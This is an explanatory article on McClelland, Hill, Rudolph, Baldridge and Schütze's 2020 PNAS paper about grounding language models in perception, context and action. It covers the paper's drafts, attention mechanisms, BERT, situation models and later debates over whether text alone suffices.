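# "Placing language in an integrated understanding system" (McClelland, Hill, Rudolph, Baldridge and Schütze, 2020)

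## The paper, its 2019 manuscript and the neural-network principles behind it

*Placing language in an integrated understanding system* (2020) is an article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) about what language models would need to understand language as people do. Its five authors argue that human language is one part of a larger brain system for understanding situations, such as a boy hitting a ball or a court striking down a law. This system also draws on sight, action and memory, whereas most language models of the time learned from written text alone. The authors argue that these models succeeded because they shared some principles with the brain, and propose using the same principles to build the parts of the system that the models lacked.

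### Authors and versions

The lead author, James McClelland, is a psychologist at Stanford University who also worked at DeepMind, the AI company in London. According to the biography for his talk *Language in an Integrated Understanding System*, he and David Rumelhart led the project behind *Parallel Distributed Processing*, a two-volume work of the mid-1980s on neural-network models of the mind. Felix Hill worked at DeepMind, Maja Rudolph at the Bosch Center for Artificial Intelligence in Germany, Jason Baldridge at Google Research in Austin, and Hinrich Schütze at LMU Munich.

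The paper grew out of a workshop that Schütze organized at Stanford in September 2017. Its subject was then the narrower one of word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language software uses to represent words. Schütze had already asked, in a 2016 talk for the *19th International Conference on Text, Speech and Dialogue*, which units of language should have embeddings and what researchers were trying to achieve with them. *A computational cognitive neuroscience perspective on word meaning in context* (McClelland, 2018), a draft section for the planned joint article, contrasts "Embeddings 1.0", where each word has one stored list of numbers, with "Embeddings 2.0", where the brain or a model builds a new list each time the word occurs, using the word, its context and whatever else is known about the scene.

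By December 2019 the article had become a proposal about understanding in general, and the five authors posted it on arXiv as *Extending Machine Language Models toward Human-Level Language Understanding* (2019). In July 2020, after OpenAI had presented its very large text-only model GPT-3, they replaced it with a thoroughly rewritten version under the same title. PNAS published the article that October under its present title, in volume 117, issue 42, pages 25966 to 25974 according to McClelland's list of *Online Publications*. Between the July version and publication, the authors reworded a sentence of the abstract and changed two frogs to three turtles in an example about memory for sentences.

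Between the December and July manuscripts, the authors kept their thesis but changed much of the supporting material and the proposed design. In December they explained attention, the central operation in modern language models, with the word *bank*. In July they used *bat* instead, added a formula and named the operation "query-based attention". They replaced a discussion of Winograd schemas (pronoun puzzles, such as whether "it" is the trophy or the suitcase in a sentence about one not fitting into the other) with one of GPT-3, and added an argument that situations are themselves made up of separable parts. The December design had a component that represented the whole situation and mediated between the objects in it. In July the authors replaced it with a component for the wider context and tentatively assigned the relations among objects to the object and language components together.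 They also replaced a survey of existing systems for answering questions about images with a sketch of a model that learns from pictures paired with descriptions.

### Learned weights in place of rules

Parallel distributed processing treats thinking as the joint activity of many simple units, loosely modelled on neurons. Each unit has a numerical level of activity, which it passes to other units through connections. Each connection multiplies the activity it carries by a weight, and these weights contain the network's knowledge. To train the network, a researcher gives it an input and compares its output with the correct one. An algorithm then adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. After very many such steps, the weights reflect the statistics of the examples, including those of rare patterns.

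Such a network represents a word or an object as a pattern of activity over many units, called a distributed representation. The word "embedding" now means much the same thing. Similar items get similar patterns, which have similar effects later in the network, so what the network learns about one item partly carries over to similar ones. McClelland and colleagues gave the example of *settee* in July 2020. A model that has rarely encountered the word can still handle it because its embedding is close to that of the much more common *couch*. In the 2018 draft, McClelland had also explained that such words have similar embeddings because the objects are alike, an idea that anticipates much of the later paper. People sit on couches and sofas in the same rooms and for the same reasons, so they write similar sentences about them, and a model trained only on those sentences learns about the similarity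 indirectly.

Classical linguistics describes language with discrete symbols and explicit rules. In a distributed network, regularities emerge from learning instead, and they can be partial. English has many partial regularities. The ending *-ed* marks the past tense of most verbs but not all, and a reader who has never met *ginormous* can guess its meaning from the words it resembles. Critics, including the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn in 1988, objected that networks often fail on combinations outside their training data, and attributed this to the lack of rules. McClelland and colleagues conceded in July 2020 that researchers were still reporting such failures, but replied that the most successful language models had no rules built in. The success of those models is good evidence that a system can become fluent without explicit rules, but much weaker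 evidence about how it will handle a truly new combination, which was the critics' concern.

### Mutual constraint satisfaction

The other principle concerns processing. In *A boy hit a man with a bat*, most readers attach *with a bat* to the verb, taking the bat to be what the boy used. If *beard* replaces *bat*, the phrase attaches to *man* instead, because a beard is more plausibly part of the man than something to hit him with. The grammar of the sentence depends on the meaning of its last word, but that word's role in the event also depends on the grammar. A program that settled the grammar before working out the meaning would therefore have to guess the grammar.

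The same holds for letters. Rumelhart wrote two sentences by hand and pasted the same scrap of handwriting into both, and readers see it as *went* in one and *event* in the other. McClelland took a similar example in speech from a 1970 experiment. If a burst of noise replaces the first sound of a word, listeners hear "heel" in *the #eel of the shoe* and "wheel" when the last word is *wagon*. Because the last word determines what they hear earlier in the phrase, listeners must briefly leave the earlier word undecided.

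In 1977 Rumelhart concluded that perception has to use many sources of information at once. *Interactive Activation and Mutual Constraint Satisfaction in Perception and Cognition* (McClelland, Mirman and colleagues, 2014) later took this argument as its starting point. Rumelhart imagined a system that keeps a running estimate of how probable each letter, word, phrase structure and meaning is, and adjusts every estimate in light of all the others until they are consistent. McClelland and Rumelhart built a working model of letter perception on this idea in 1981. Later researchers described the process in terms borrowed from physics. Each possible interpretation has an "energy" that is low when its parts agree, and the network moves step by step towards lower energy. The December manuscript mentions this link, but the July rewrite omits it.

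### Elman's next-word network

Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, applied these ideas to sequences, with a network that had to predict the next word of a sentence. It received the current word, w(t), together with a copy of its own internal state from one step earlier, h(t−1). In the notation of McClelland and colleagues the new state is

h(t) = f( W_hi · w(t) + W_hh · h(t−1) ),

where the two W's are tables of connection weights and f is a function that keeps the numbers within a limited range. A third table, W_oh, turns h(t) into a probability for each word that might come next. Training compares these probabilities with the word that did come and adjusts all three tables a little. The old state feeds into the new one, so traces of earlier words persist, and this is the network's only memory of the sentence.

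Elman trained the network on short sentences such as *man eats bread* and *dog chases cat*, then grouped the words by the similarity of the internal states they produced. The words separated into nouns and verbs, with finer groups within each, such as animate nouns. The words were unlabelled, but these categories emerged because words of the same kind predict similar continuations. In 1991 Elman moved on to sentences like *boy who sees girls chases dogs*, where *chases* has to agree with *boy* and not with the nearer *girls*. The network learned to predict the right form of the verb, which it could not have done from a record of neighbouring words alone. McClelland had studied the design early. In *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988) trained it on strings from a small artificial grammar and found that it could become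 a perfect recognizer of that grammar, with internal states that carried information about the whole path so far.

Language models still learn by prediction, and recent work suggests one reason why such a simple task teaches them so much. According to *Linguistic structure from a bottleneck on sequential information processing*, published in November 2025, human languages are structured to limit how much information one must carry over from earlier words to predict later ones. Neural networks have trouble with artificial languages that lack this property. If that is right, grammar emerges in these models partly because human language already suits learners with limited memory.

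However, Elman used toy languages, and for many years the method seemed unable to scale beyond them. The obstacle was that predicting a word may require information from any distance back in the text, and the network must still have access to it. Both manuscripts illustrate this with a story in which John puts beer in a cooler and goes off to play volleyball. While he is away, someone takes the beer out. When John comes back and opens the cooler, he finds that the beer is … *gone*. If the person had taken the ice instead, the last word would be *warm*.

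McClelland and colleagues explain the difficulty differently in the two versions. In December 2019 they stressed that the learning signal tends to shrink exponentially as it passes back through the steps. If each step halved it, an error twenty words after its cause would reach that cause at about a millionth of its strength. Long short-term memory (LSTM) networks eased this problem with learned gates that control what enters and leaves the internal state. In July 2020 McClelland and colleagues stressed that the state still has a fixed length in LSTMs. The same few hundred or thousand numbers have to hold the gist of one sentence or of a whole chapter.

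### Attention, with a worked example

A model with attention keeps a separate vector (a list of numbers) for every word in its context span, the stretch of text it can use at one time, and looks up what it needs instead of compressing the past into one vector. Suppose the model has to work out which kind of bat is meant in *John hit the ball with the bat*, the July manuscript's example. From *bat* it computes a query, **q**, another vector of the same length. McClelland and colleagues paraphrase the query as a question about whether some action in the context would favour one kind of bat, though the query itself is only numbers. The rest of the lookup takes three steps.

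The model compares the query with the vector **v**_j of each context word:

s_j = cos(**q**, **v**_j)

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. Next, it turns these similarities into positive weights that add up to 1:

w_j = e^(g·s_j) / Σ_k e^(g·s_k)

The sum runs over all the words in the context span, and g is a scale factor. Finally, it multiplies each word's vector by its weight and adds the results to get the attention vector Σ_j w_j **v**_j.

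The similarities below are invented, with g = 5 and the two occurrences of *the* left out.

| Context word | Similarity s | e^(5s) | Weight w |
|---|---|---|---|
| hit | 0.8 | 54.6 | 0.77 |
| with | 0.5 | 12.2 | 0.17 |
| ball | 0.2 | 2.7 | 0.04 |
| John | 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.02 |

The attention vector is therefore about three quarters *hit*, plus some *with* and traces of the rest. When the model combines it with the vector for *bat*, the result moves towards sports equipment and away from the animal. The exponential makes the weights differ more than the similarities do. *Hit* matches the query 1.6 times as well as *with* but gets four and a half times the weight. The scale factor, g, controls how strong this effect is. At g = 1 the four weights would be 0.36, 0.27, 0.20 and 0.18, close to a plain average, while at g = 20 *hit* would get more than 99 per cent of the weight.

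Distance does not appear in the formula, so a word from two pages back can have as much influence as an adjacent one if it is still within the context span. The learning signal travels back to that word just as directly. In the story of the cooler, the model can draw directly on the sentence about the theft.

The July formula is simplified. As McClelland and colleagues had explained in December, models in use derive two further vectors from each context word, a key to compare with the query and a value to pass on. These models also usually compare the query and key with a scaled dot product, which depends on the vectors' lengths as well as their directions, whereas the cosine depends only on direction.

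### BERT and Rumelhart's idea

BERT, a text-only model that Google released in 2018, was the paper's main example of attention. It learns by restoring words that researchers have hidden or randomly replaced in a block of text, usually two sentences long. For every word, the model queries all the others, before and after it. Several attention operations, called heads, run in parallel and can pick up different relations, and the process repeats over a series of stages. After the first stage, the vector for *bat* reflects *hit* and vice versa, and the next stage starts from these revised vectors. McClelland and colleagues saw this as mutual constraint satisfaction "as Rumelhart envisioned". They also saw emergence in BERT, because other researchers could reconstruct much of a sentence's grammatical structure from its internal vectors although nobody had built grammar in. The vectors can also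 capture shades of meaning. The English word *ball* can be *balle* or *ballon* in French, and slight differences between the vectors for *ball* in different sentences help a translation system choose.

BERT differs from Rumelhart's scheme in two ways. Rumelhart's estimates were to keep adjusting until they agreed, while BERT stops after a fixed number of stages, whether or not anything has settled. BERT also receives text already divided into words and pieces of words, so it never has to resolve the ambiguity between *went* and *event*. But as in Rumelhart's scheme, grammar and meaning influence each other in BERT, and later studies have tested for this.

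*Evidence Against Syntactic Encapsulation in Large Language Models*, from 2026, finds that meaning affects some of the attention heads in BERT that specialize in grammatical relations. In four of the six relations tested, including those between a verb and its subject and between a verb and its direct object, the heads gave more weight to the correct link when the sentence made sense. There was no reliable effect for indirect objects or adverbs, and the effect for objects of prepositions disappeared in a different construction. *Finding structure during incremental speech comprehension*, from 2024, compares BERT with human listeners. In a sentence that opens with *The dog found in the park*, the dog may have found something or someone may have found the dog. As such sentences unfolded, BERT's preference between the two readings followed cues that also guide people, such as how often the verb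 takes an object.

The field has since mostly moved away from two-way processing. In the December 2019 manuscript, McClelland and colleagues listed it as a key ingredient of the best models, but also noted how much a strictly left-to-right model could do. Except for BERT, the models examined in *Do Language Models Know Who Did What to Whom?* (2026) attend only to the words already given. In such a model, the vector for an early, ambiguous word doesn't change when a later word resolves the ambiguity, and only the vectors at positions after that can reflect both words. Listeners seem to fall in between, since they use everything that came before a word and a short stretch of what comes after. In July 2020, McClelland and colleagues chose a hybrid of this kind for their own proposal. GPT-3, which had prompted them to rewrite the paper, worked from left to right.

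## Situations: what the authors said text-only models lacked

BERT processes text in both directions and GPT-3 from left to right, but both learned from text alone. McClelland and colleagues considered this shared limit more important than the difference, because a model trained only on text has no direct contact with the situations the text describes.

### Situations and construals

The July 2020 manuscript defines situations as "collections of entities, their properties and relations, and patterns of change in them". Examples include a cat on a mat, a baseball game with many smaller events inside it, and a change of opinion among biologists about which genus a tree belongs to. The entities can be people, places, beliefs, contracts or words, and they need not exist.

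McClelland and colleagues describe understanding a situation as building a representation of the things involved, their properties, how they interact and what results. They call this representation a construal because it may be incomplete or wrong. A construal depends on the culture and purposes of the person forming it. When someone else is describing the situation, it also depends on what the listener thinks the speaker knows and wants. The listener can improve it by asking questions or by going to look.

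Under this definition, a system without eyes or a body that had only read text would understand a situation if its internal states captured who was involved and what happened to them. The paper's criticism of text-only models is therefore an empirical claim about what they learn. McClelland and colleagues also grant that people learn many things mainly through language, including facts that nobody can see, such as who owns an object.

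McClelland and colleagues also thought that representing situations might help answer the old complaint that neural networks fail on new combinations. Suppose John picks an apple and gives it to Mary. The apple changes hands, and almost everything else stays the same. A short sentence can describe the event because the event has few parts. A network that learned to represent such events might therefore pick up their separable structure from experience, without built-in rules. The researchers expected this structure to be approximate, and saw that as an advantage.

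Their main example of a construal is a two-sentence passage: John spreads jam on some bread, and the knife had been dipped in poison. Most readers conclude that John is in danger if he eats the bread, although neither sentence mentions danger, eating or poison touching food. To conclude this, a reader has to assume that John spread the jam with a knife and that *the knife* refers to it. The words *had been* place the dipping before the spreading. Poison clings to a blade, so some of it passes to the jam and then to the bread. If the second sentence were changed so that someone dipped the knife in poison afterwards, the bread would be safe, though nearly all the words would be the same.

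These inferences are about a knife, a slice of bread and a man, and someone watching a silent film could make the same ones. They can be wrong, since John may have used a spoon. In the longer version from December 2019, McClelland and colleagues had John eat the bread and begin to feel sick, so the reader also infers a cause for the sickness.

### Evidence from memory and eye movements

Psychologists have tested whether people build such representations. In the best-known experiment, reported in *Sentence memory* (Bransford, Barclay and Franks, 1972), participants listened to sentences and later had to say which ones they had heard. Some heard *Three turtles rested on a floating log, and a fish swam beneath them*. Others heard the same sentence with *beside* instead of *on*. In the test, both groups were given their sentence with the last word changed from *them* to *it*.

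*Situation Models in Language Comprehension and Memory* (Zwaan and Radvansky, 1998) reports that people who had heard *on* often accepted the altered sentence as the one they had heard, while people who had heard *beside* rarely did. Changing the pronoun puts the fish in a different place if the turtles are beside the log, but not if they are on it, because a fish that swims under the turtles then also swims under the log.

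Only the scene explains why people notice a swap of *them* and *it* in one version of the turtle sentence but overlook the same swap in the other. The two words refer to different things in both versions, so the swap changes the sentence's meaning by the same amount each time. Psychologists have long known that people quickly forget a sentence's wording and keep its gist. *Context Breeds False Memories for Indeterminate Sentences* describes classic studies in which people wrongly recognized a passive version of an active sentence after less than half a minute. A compact memory of the sentence's own meaning would explain that result, but not the difference between the two turtle sentences.

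The finding has had little direct replication. The one recorded attempt to replicate Bransford and colleagues, a Bulgarian study that Rachev registered in 2025, found no significant effect of this kind, though the replication atlas that lists it classes the outcome as uninformative. Other evidence is consistent with the original finding. Zwaan and Radvansky describe a study in which students who watched a short film and students who heard the story read aloud recalled it with a similar structure. In another, college students who understood written stories well also understood picture stories well, with a correlation of 0.82, though general ability could account for some of that. Third-grade soccer experts recalled 54 per cent of the ideas in a text about a match, while seventh-grade novices recalled 42 per cent. This difference is hard to explain unless knowledge of soccer helped the younger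 children work out what was happening.

People also combine words with what they see very quickly. Altmann and Kamide (2007), in *The real-time mediation of visual attention by language and world knowledge*, tracked the eyes of people looking at a scene that included a full glass of beer and an empty wine glass. They heard a sentence that began either *the man will drink* or *the man has drunk*, and looked more often at the beer after *will drink* and at the empty wine glass after *has drunk*. They did this before hearing the name of any drink, so they must have combined the tense of the verb, the contents of the glasses and their knowledge of what drinking does to a glass. (Both manuscripts of the 2020 paper swap the drinks.)

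The representations are often partial, as the word "construal" implies. *Is color continuously activated in mental simulations across a broader discourse context?* found that information about an object's colour stayed active over two sentences but faded once the text turned to other objects. Outside language, *Constructing causal stories* (2026) reports three experiments in which people misremembered events in ways that fitted their causal model of what had happened.

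These findings are good evidence that people represent the scene a sentence describes, but they are much less useful for deciding whether a machine does. A model with attention keeps access to the wording of a sentence within its context span, so it can easily distinguish *them* from *it*. It would not make the error that reveals a representation of the scene in people, whether or not it had one. To find out, researchers have to give models problems to solve or examine their internal states.

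### The charges of 2019 and 2020

In their December 2019 manuscript, McClelland and colleagues relied on Winograd schemas, such as the pronoun puzzle about the trophy and the suitcase. A person who pictures the situation gets the answer as a by-product. They acknowledged that models were scoring ever higher on such puzzles, but added that the best models still failed on altered test items that do not fool people. The support for this was thin, because the study they cited, by Jia and Liang, tested reading comprehension rather than Winograd schemas and dates from 2017, the year before BERT.

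Leading models now solve Winograd schemas routinely, so this criticism of them is out of date. By the manuscript's own reasoning, the models may have learned to represent situations, or they may reach the answer some other way. People do not always build a scene either. In *What can language models tell us about human cognition*, Connell and Lynott (2024) give the example of someone who overhears talk of the beach, ice cream and swimming, and can guess that the plans are for summer just because those words tend to occur near *summer*.

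In July 2020, McClelland and colleagues criticized GPT-3, taking most of their criticisms from OpenAI's report on the model. GPT-3 did worse than people on "common sense physics" and on carefully constructed tests of whether one sentence follows from another. It had needed far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. The gains from adding more text might be shrinking, and OpenAI's researchers thought that progress might require more fundamental changes.

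The sentence tests came from Adversarial NLI, a benchmark whose makers had people write items specifically to defeat the models of the day. Low scores were therefore part of the design and are weak evidence about later models. Models remained weak for longer on written questions about everyday physics. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* (Pavlick, 2023) mentions a test that asked for ways to get a sofa onto the roof of a house without a pulley, a ladder or a crane, on which models did very poorly compared with people. Ordinary questions of this kind no longer distinguish the leading models from people.

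The worry about shrinking gains has held up least well. Models have improved enormously since GPT-3, partly because of more data. But developers also added images and trained models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and the training strengthens whatever led to successful ones. Because today's models had more than text, their success does not show that text was enough, and their remaining failures cannot simply be blamed on text-only training.

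Those failures can be odd. Tenenbaum (2026), in *Language Is Not All You Need*, reports that in December 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got a perfect score on the AIME, a very hard mathematics contest for American high-school students, but less than 75 per cent on a contest for third and fourth graders. Tenenbaum also describes a study by Schulze Buschoff and colleagues, published in January 2025, that showed models pictures of stacked blocks. The models could name the blocks' colours but struggled to match people's judgments of whether the stack would stand. Both results are old by the standards of the field. The second also poses a problem for the 2020 paper, because these models had learned from pictures and still lacked a human grasp of falling blocks.

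### Whether text can be enough

*The debate over understanding in AI's large language models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2023) describes a heated dispute over whether models understand language and the physical and social situations it encodes. In 2020, Bender and Koller made the best-known case that they don't. They took meaning to be the relation between a piece of language and what its speaker intends to communicate, and argued that a model that sees only the language "cannot in principle" learn that relation. In their thought experiment, an octopus taps a telegraph cable between two people on separate islands and learns to imitate one of them. It does well with small talk, but when the other person reports a bear attack and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, it can't help because it has never come across a bear or a stick.

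McClelland and colleagues did not go that far, but they cited a related argument by Bisk and colleagues. *Experience Grounds Language* (2020) ranks five sources from which a system could learn language. The lowest two are text, first from a small collection and then from the whole internet, and the higher three are perception, action and social life.

Pavlick replies that the premise about human learning is plainly true but the conclusion does not follow. Many philosophers hold that a word gets its meaning largely from its role in thought and inference. Children's idea of a raccoon does not seem to depend on any feature they can observe. And if meaning does require a link to the world, that link can run through other people. Readers who never met Jean Pavlick, the author's grandmother, can refer to her after reading her name, because the person who wrote it knew her. A model trained on what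 people have written about red things is linked to those things in a similar way. Pavlick notes that Piantadosi and Hill made a partly overlapping argument in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022). Felix Hill was also a co-author of the 2020 paper.

Pavlick's group also tested whether a few examples are enough to attach a text-only model's colour words to actual colours. They should be if the model has learned how colours relate to one another, just as someone lost in the woods who learns which way is north can work out south. The group gave models a sample of primary and secondary colours plus 54 shades of pink and red. The largest models could then name colours far from pink and red, such as navy, well above chance, though far from perfectly. In another study, the group fed images to a text-only model through a simple linear mapping and asked for captions. Even when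 the image system had learned nothing from language, the captions were roughly right, with errors such as calling a tennis racket a baseball bat.

These results count against Bender and Koller's "in principle" claim. They bear less directly on the criticism in the 2020 paper, since knowing that navy is a dark blue is different from keeping track of a particular knife. Two other studies address that criticism more directly. Li, Nye and Andreas, in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021), gave text-only models descriptions of changing scenes, such as someone pouring coloured liquids between beakers. A simple linear readout could recover the objects' current properties from the models' internal vectors. When the researchers altered those vectors, the text the models went on to write changed to match. This is something like a situation representation, learned from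 text. Kim and Schuster, in *Entity Tracking in Language Models* (2023), asked models what was in each of several boxes after a series of moves. GPT-3 could not do this, but models in the GPT-3.5 series, whose training had included a large amount of computer code, could. Code is still text, but learning to predict it may require a model to keep track of what each variable contains, as a programmer must.

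So text can teach a model to represent at least simple situations, and the 2020 paper's criticism is wrong if it means that text cannot teach this at all. The weaker claim that text teaches this badly is harder to test. Pavlick explains that a fair comparison needs two models that learn from identical language, one of them with perception or action added, and nobody knows the right way to add it. Pavlick's group tried this comparison with cooking videos and found no measurable difference, but Pavlick does not treat the result as evidence because the model trained with video may have been poor.

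Tenenbaum defends the weaker charge with a different argument. Young children and mice can predict what objects will do, and mice do so without language and with a brain about a thousandth the size of a person's. On this view, language builds on an earlier capacity to model the world. Tenenbaum and three co-workers used a language model only to translate written descriptions of red and yellow blocks on a table into small simulation programs. The programs calculated whether more red or yellow blocks would fall off if someone bumped the table, and predicted people's answers almost as well as a similar model did for pictures.

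Tenenbaum and McClelland agree that language is one part of a larger system, but they disagree about where the rest of the system comes from. Tenenbaum holds that brains can model the world from the start. In the 2020 paper, representations of situations emerge from learning, given the right kinds of experience. The blocks study fits Tenenbaum's view better, since its simulations work without any training on the task. But as Tenenbaum acknowledges, people wrote at least part of the code for the most accurate models of this kind. A theory of the mind has to explain how a brain would come to have such code.

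### A hundred thousand lifetimes of language

The criticism about data has held up best. In *The Emergent Mind*, a 2025 podcast interview from the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute, McClelland said that current models learn from about a hundred thousand times as much language as a person experiences, using the example of a 20-year-old and a DeepSeek model released earlier that year.

A rough calculation supports this. DeepSeek reported 14.8 trillion training tokens for V3, the model underlying its R1 of January 2025. A token is a word or a piece of one, and at three quarters of a word per token this comes to about 11 trillion words. Suppose that a person hears or reads 20,000 words a day, which is a little over two hours of continuous speech. By the age of 20 that person has met

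20,000 × 365 × 20 ≈ 146 million words,

and the ratio is about 76,000. With 10,000 words a day it would be about 150,000, and with 40,000 about 38,000. McClelland's figure is the right order of magnitude.

The ratio exaggerates the gap in one respect, because DeepSeek's model can answer questions about law, chemistry and medieval history in many languages, which no 20-year-old can do. Fluency alone takes far less text. Tenenbaum points out that GPT-2, a much smaller and older model, predicts how the human brain responds to sentences, though it too learned from more than a lifetime's worth of words.

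In 2020 McClelland and colleagues expected sight, sound, touch and action to reduce the need for text, because each source of information helps a learner make sense of the others. Children blind from birth pose a problem for any version of this idea that relies mainly on vision. According to research that Pavlick cites, they develop language largely in line with sighted children, and they do not need thousands of times more speech. They do still have touch, movement and other people. By 2025 McClelland was emphasizing how the brain learns. In the interview for the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute, McClelland said that nobody yet understands why this learning is so efficient, and looked for the answer in how synapses change. That would make the learning procedure part of what the models lack.

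## The proposed system: language joined to vision, context and action

McClelland and colleagues modelled their proposal on the human brain, where language areas work with many others. In July 2020 they described five subsystems of the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer. One represents what a person sees, another represents the sounds of speech, and the other three represent objects, the wider context, and language. Connections run both ways within and between these subsystems, so seeing a baseball game can settle which meaning of *bat* is intended, and hearing the word can change how someone interprets the scene.

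### Evidence from brain damage and films

The object area lies near the front of the temporal lobe. People with damage there struggle to name objects. They also grasp objects wrongly for their intended use, cannot match them with the sounds they make, and have trouble pairing pictures of things that go together. Several of these tasks need no words, so the damage must affect knowledge of the objects and not just their names. In computer models of the condition, this area is the middle layer of a network, with two-way connections to layers for an object's appearance, name and other properties. A picture activates a pattern in the middle layer, which then activates the name. When researchers remove units from that layer, the model makes errors like the patients'.

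A network of areas mainly in the parietal lobes represents context, such as a detective's search of a suspect's apartment. In brain scans of people following long stories, activity in these areas stays fairly stable through a scene lasting tens of seconds and shifts when the next scene begins, while activity in visual and speech areas changes from moment to moment. The pattern for a given scene is largely the same whether people watch it in a film, hear or read a description of it, or recall the film later. This is the best support for the paper's thesis, because the brain seems to represent a scene in much the same way with or without words.

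The proposed role of the language areas is more speculative. Damage to the outer surface of the frontal and parietal lobes can leave people unable to speak fluently but still able to understand concrete nouns. These patients have more trouble with verbs and abstract nouns, and the most with words like *if* and *by*, which express relations. They also reason poorly about relations. McClelland and colleagues tentatively concluded that the brain represents relations among objects partly in its language system. However, a stroke often damages neighbouring areas together, so patients could lose both relational language and relational reasoning even if the two depend on different areas.

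McClelland and colleagues gave their December 2019 design a separate component for the whole situation because they thought that representing the whole event would capture its meaning better than direct links between its parts. For example, the dog in *the boy ran to the dog* is probably friendlier than the one in *the boy ran from the dog*, though both sentences involve a boy, a dog and running. Both the December and July versions rely on the film studies, which fit either design, so the case for dropping this component in July rests mostly on the evidence from brain damage.

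### A model that learns from pictures and descriptions

The July manuscript turns the brain sketch into a plan for a model that learns from pictures paired with written descriptions. A series of pairs forms an episode, and several episodes form a story. Suppose that one picture shows a boy swinging at a ball, with the description *The boy hits the ball with a bat*. The model would process it roughly as follows:

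1. The language subsystem receives the words and the object subsystem receives the picture, with some words or objects missing or distorted.
2. Each subsystem tries to restore what is missing, as BERT does with hidden words. Through attention, every word can draw on all the other words and on all the objects, and every object can do the same. If *bat* is missing from the sentence, the picture can supply it. If something hides the bat in the picture, the sentence can help.
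3. The context subsystem compresses the pair into a shorter representation, drawing on the ones it made for earlier pairs in the episode.
4. When the next pair arrives, the object and language subsystems can consult the context. If the new description is *He drops it and runs*, the context can help to identify *it* as the bat.

A separate memory would store information from earlier episodes.

McClelland and colleagues neither built nor tested this model, and they acknowledged that it left important issues open. It has no counterpart to the frontal-lobe system that directs thought and behaviour towards the current task. They also did not explain how the model would pick out the objects in a picture, which the whole plan depends on. In December, they had discussed a system that represented each picture as a graph of objects, properties and relations. To answer *what is the object beside the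 yellow bowl?*, it found the bowl and followed the link for "beside". They preferred such structure to emerge through learning, but recognized that matching the performance of a system with built-in structure would be a challenge.

The proposed model would also only observe. McClelland and colleagues thought a learner would understand cause and effect best by acting and seeing what happened, and they cited as evidence an earlier experiment that Hill and McClelland had worked on.

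### An agent in a virtual room

Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019), in *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent*, trained a simulated agent to follow instructions such as *find a toothbrush* or *put the picture frame on the bed* in a 3D room. At each step, one network processed the agent's first-person view and another processed the instruction. A third combined their outputs with a memory of earlier steps and selected one of 26 actions, such as moving forward, looking up or gripping an object. The agent learned by reinforcement, with a reward for each instruction it carried out. According to McClelland and colleagues, the instructions covered 50 objects and took up to 70 steps to complete.

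In the main test, the agent practised lifting every object in a set but placing only some of them on a bed or a tray. Hill and colleagues then told it to place the others. It succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time, without further training and without any built-in representation of objects. According to the 2020 paper, the agent had learned to lift 20 objects and place 10 of them, but the appendix of the original study lists 20 objects for placing in training (two of them twice) and 10 for the test. That makes the test easier, because the agent had practised placing about two thirds of the objects rather than half.

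McClelland and colleagues also mention separate, smaller tests that gave worse results for an agent in a flat grid world and for a network that saw only still images. The table shows how well each learner handled combinations missing from its training.

| Test | Learner or training | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Placing objects, after practice with 3 of 10 | 3D room, first-person view | 63% |
| | Flat grid, view centred on the agent | 60% |
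| | Flat grid, fixed view from above | 40% |
| Finding an object by colour and shape | Agent in a 3D room | 100% |
| | Network with one still image | 80% |
| Finding something that is *not* a named object | Trained with 6 objects | 40% |
| | Trained with 40 objects | 60% |
| | Trained with 100 objects | 78% |

Most of the grid agent's disadvantage disappeared when Hill and colleagues kept the world flat but centred the view on the agent, so the point of view mattered more than the third dimension. The comparison with still images is harder to interpret because the agent could walk up to the objects and see them from many angles, while the other network had only the first frame, taken from a distance. Hill and colleagues describe the agent's richer experience as effectively additional training data. A network that watched recordings of the agent's view might have done as well, but the experiment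 does not show whether it would.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection

Anyone who understands *John loves Mary* also understands *Mary loves John*, even without having heard it before. Fodor and Pylyshyn called this property systematicity and argued that a mind must be compositional by design to have it. A network might happen to learn some new combinations, but nothing about networks guarantees that it will.

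The agent shows that a network without rules can apply a familiar action to an object it has never used that way. Language was probably not the main reason it could do this. In a further test, some agents collected coloured shapes by following a written instruction, while others had to learn from the reward which kind was correct. Both groups scored well above chance on new combinations of colour and shape, and the gap between them almost disappeared with more training. This fits the 2020 paper's suggestion that networks can learn compositional structure from the situations themselves.

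However, the agent never had to distinguish two sentences with the same words in different roles, as in the John and Mary example. Lifting was also nearly the same movement for every object, so it was fairly easy to transfer to a new one. The results for negation are what Fodor and Pylyshyn would have predicted. After training with six objects, an agent told to find something that was *not* a particular new object went to that object more often than chance. Hill and colleagues suspect that it had learned each phrase with *not* as a name for the other objects in its training. The same network did much better when trained with 100 objects, so its grasp of *not* depended on how much experience it had.

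Hill and colleagues acknowledged that their agent "in no way exhibits complete systematicity", but added that people are not perfectly systematic either. The experiment therefore counters the claim that networks need built-in rules to generalize in this way, though it does not explain why people understand *Mary loves John* so reliably.

### From grasping a cup to grasping an idea

Most of what people talk about is less concrete than a toy on a bed. McClelland and colleagues proposed that understanding of laws, beliefs and theories could build on concrete understanding through metaphor. They cited theories that the brain understands *grasp* partly with the circuits it uses to grab things, and reuses them to understand *grasping an idea*. Words vary in how directly they connect to the world. *Career*, for example, is linked to abstract words like *work*, but also to *path*, which people can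 picture. An agent that had learned about space and action would give a model a foundation for such links.

The proposal is least developed in its treatment of abstract language. Knowing what it is like to grab a cup may help a learner understand the word *grasp*, but it is almost no help in understanding any particular idea. The December version had a harder example, Brexit, which is absent from the July version. McClelland and colleagues noted that actual people had taken part in concrete events, but that the issues "can only be communicated through language". They asked how a model could understand something so complex, and suggested storing what it read in a fast memory.

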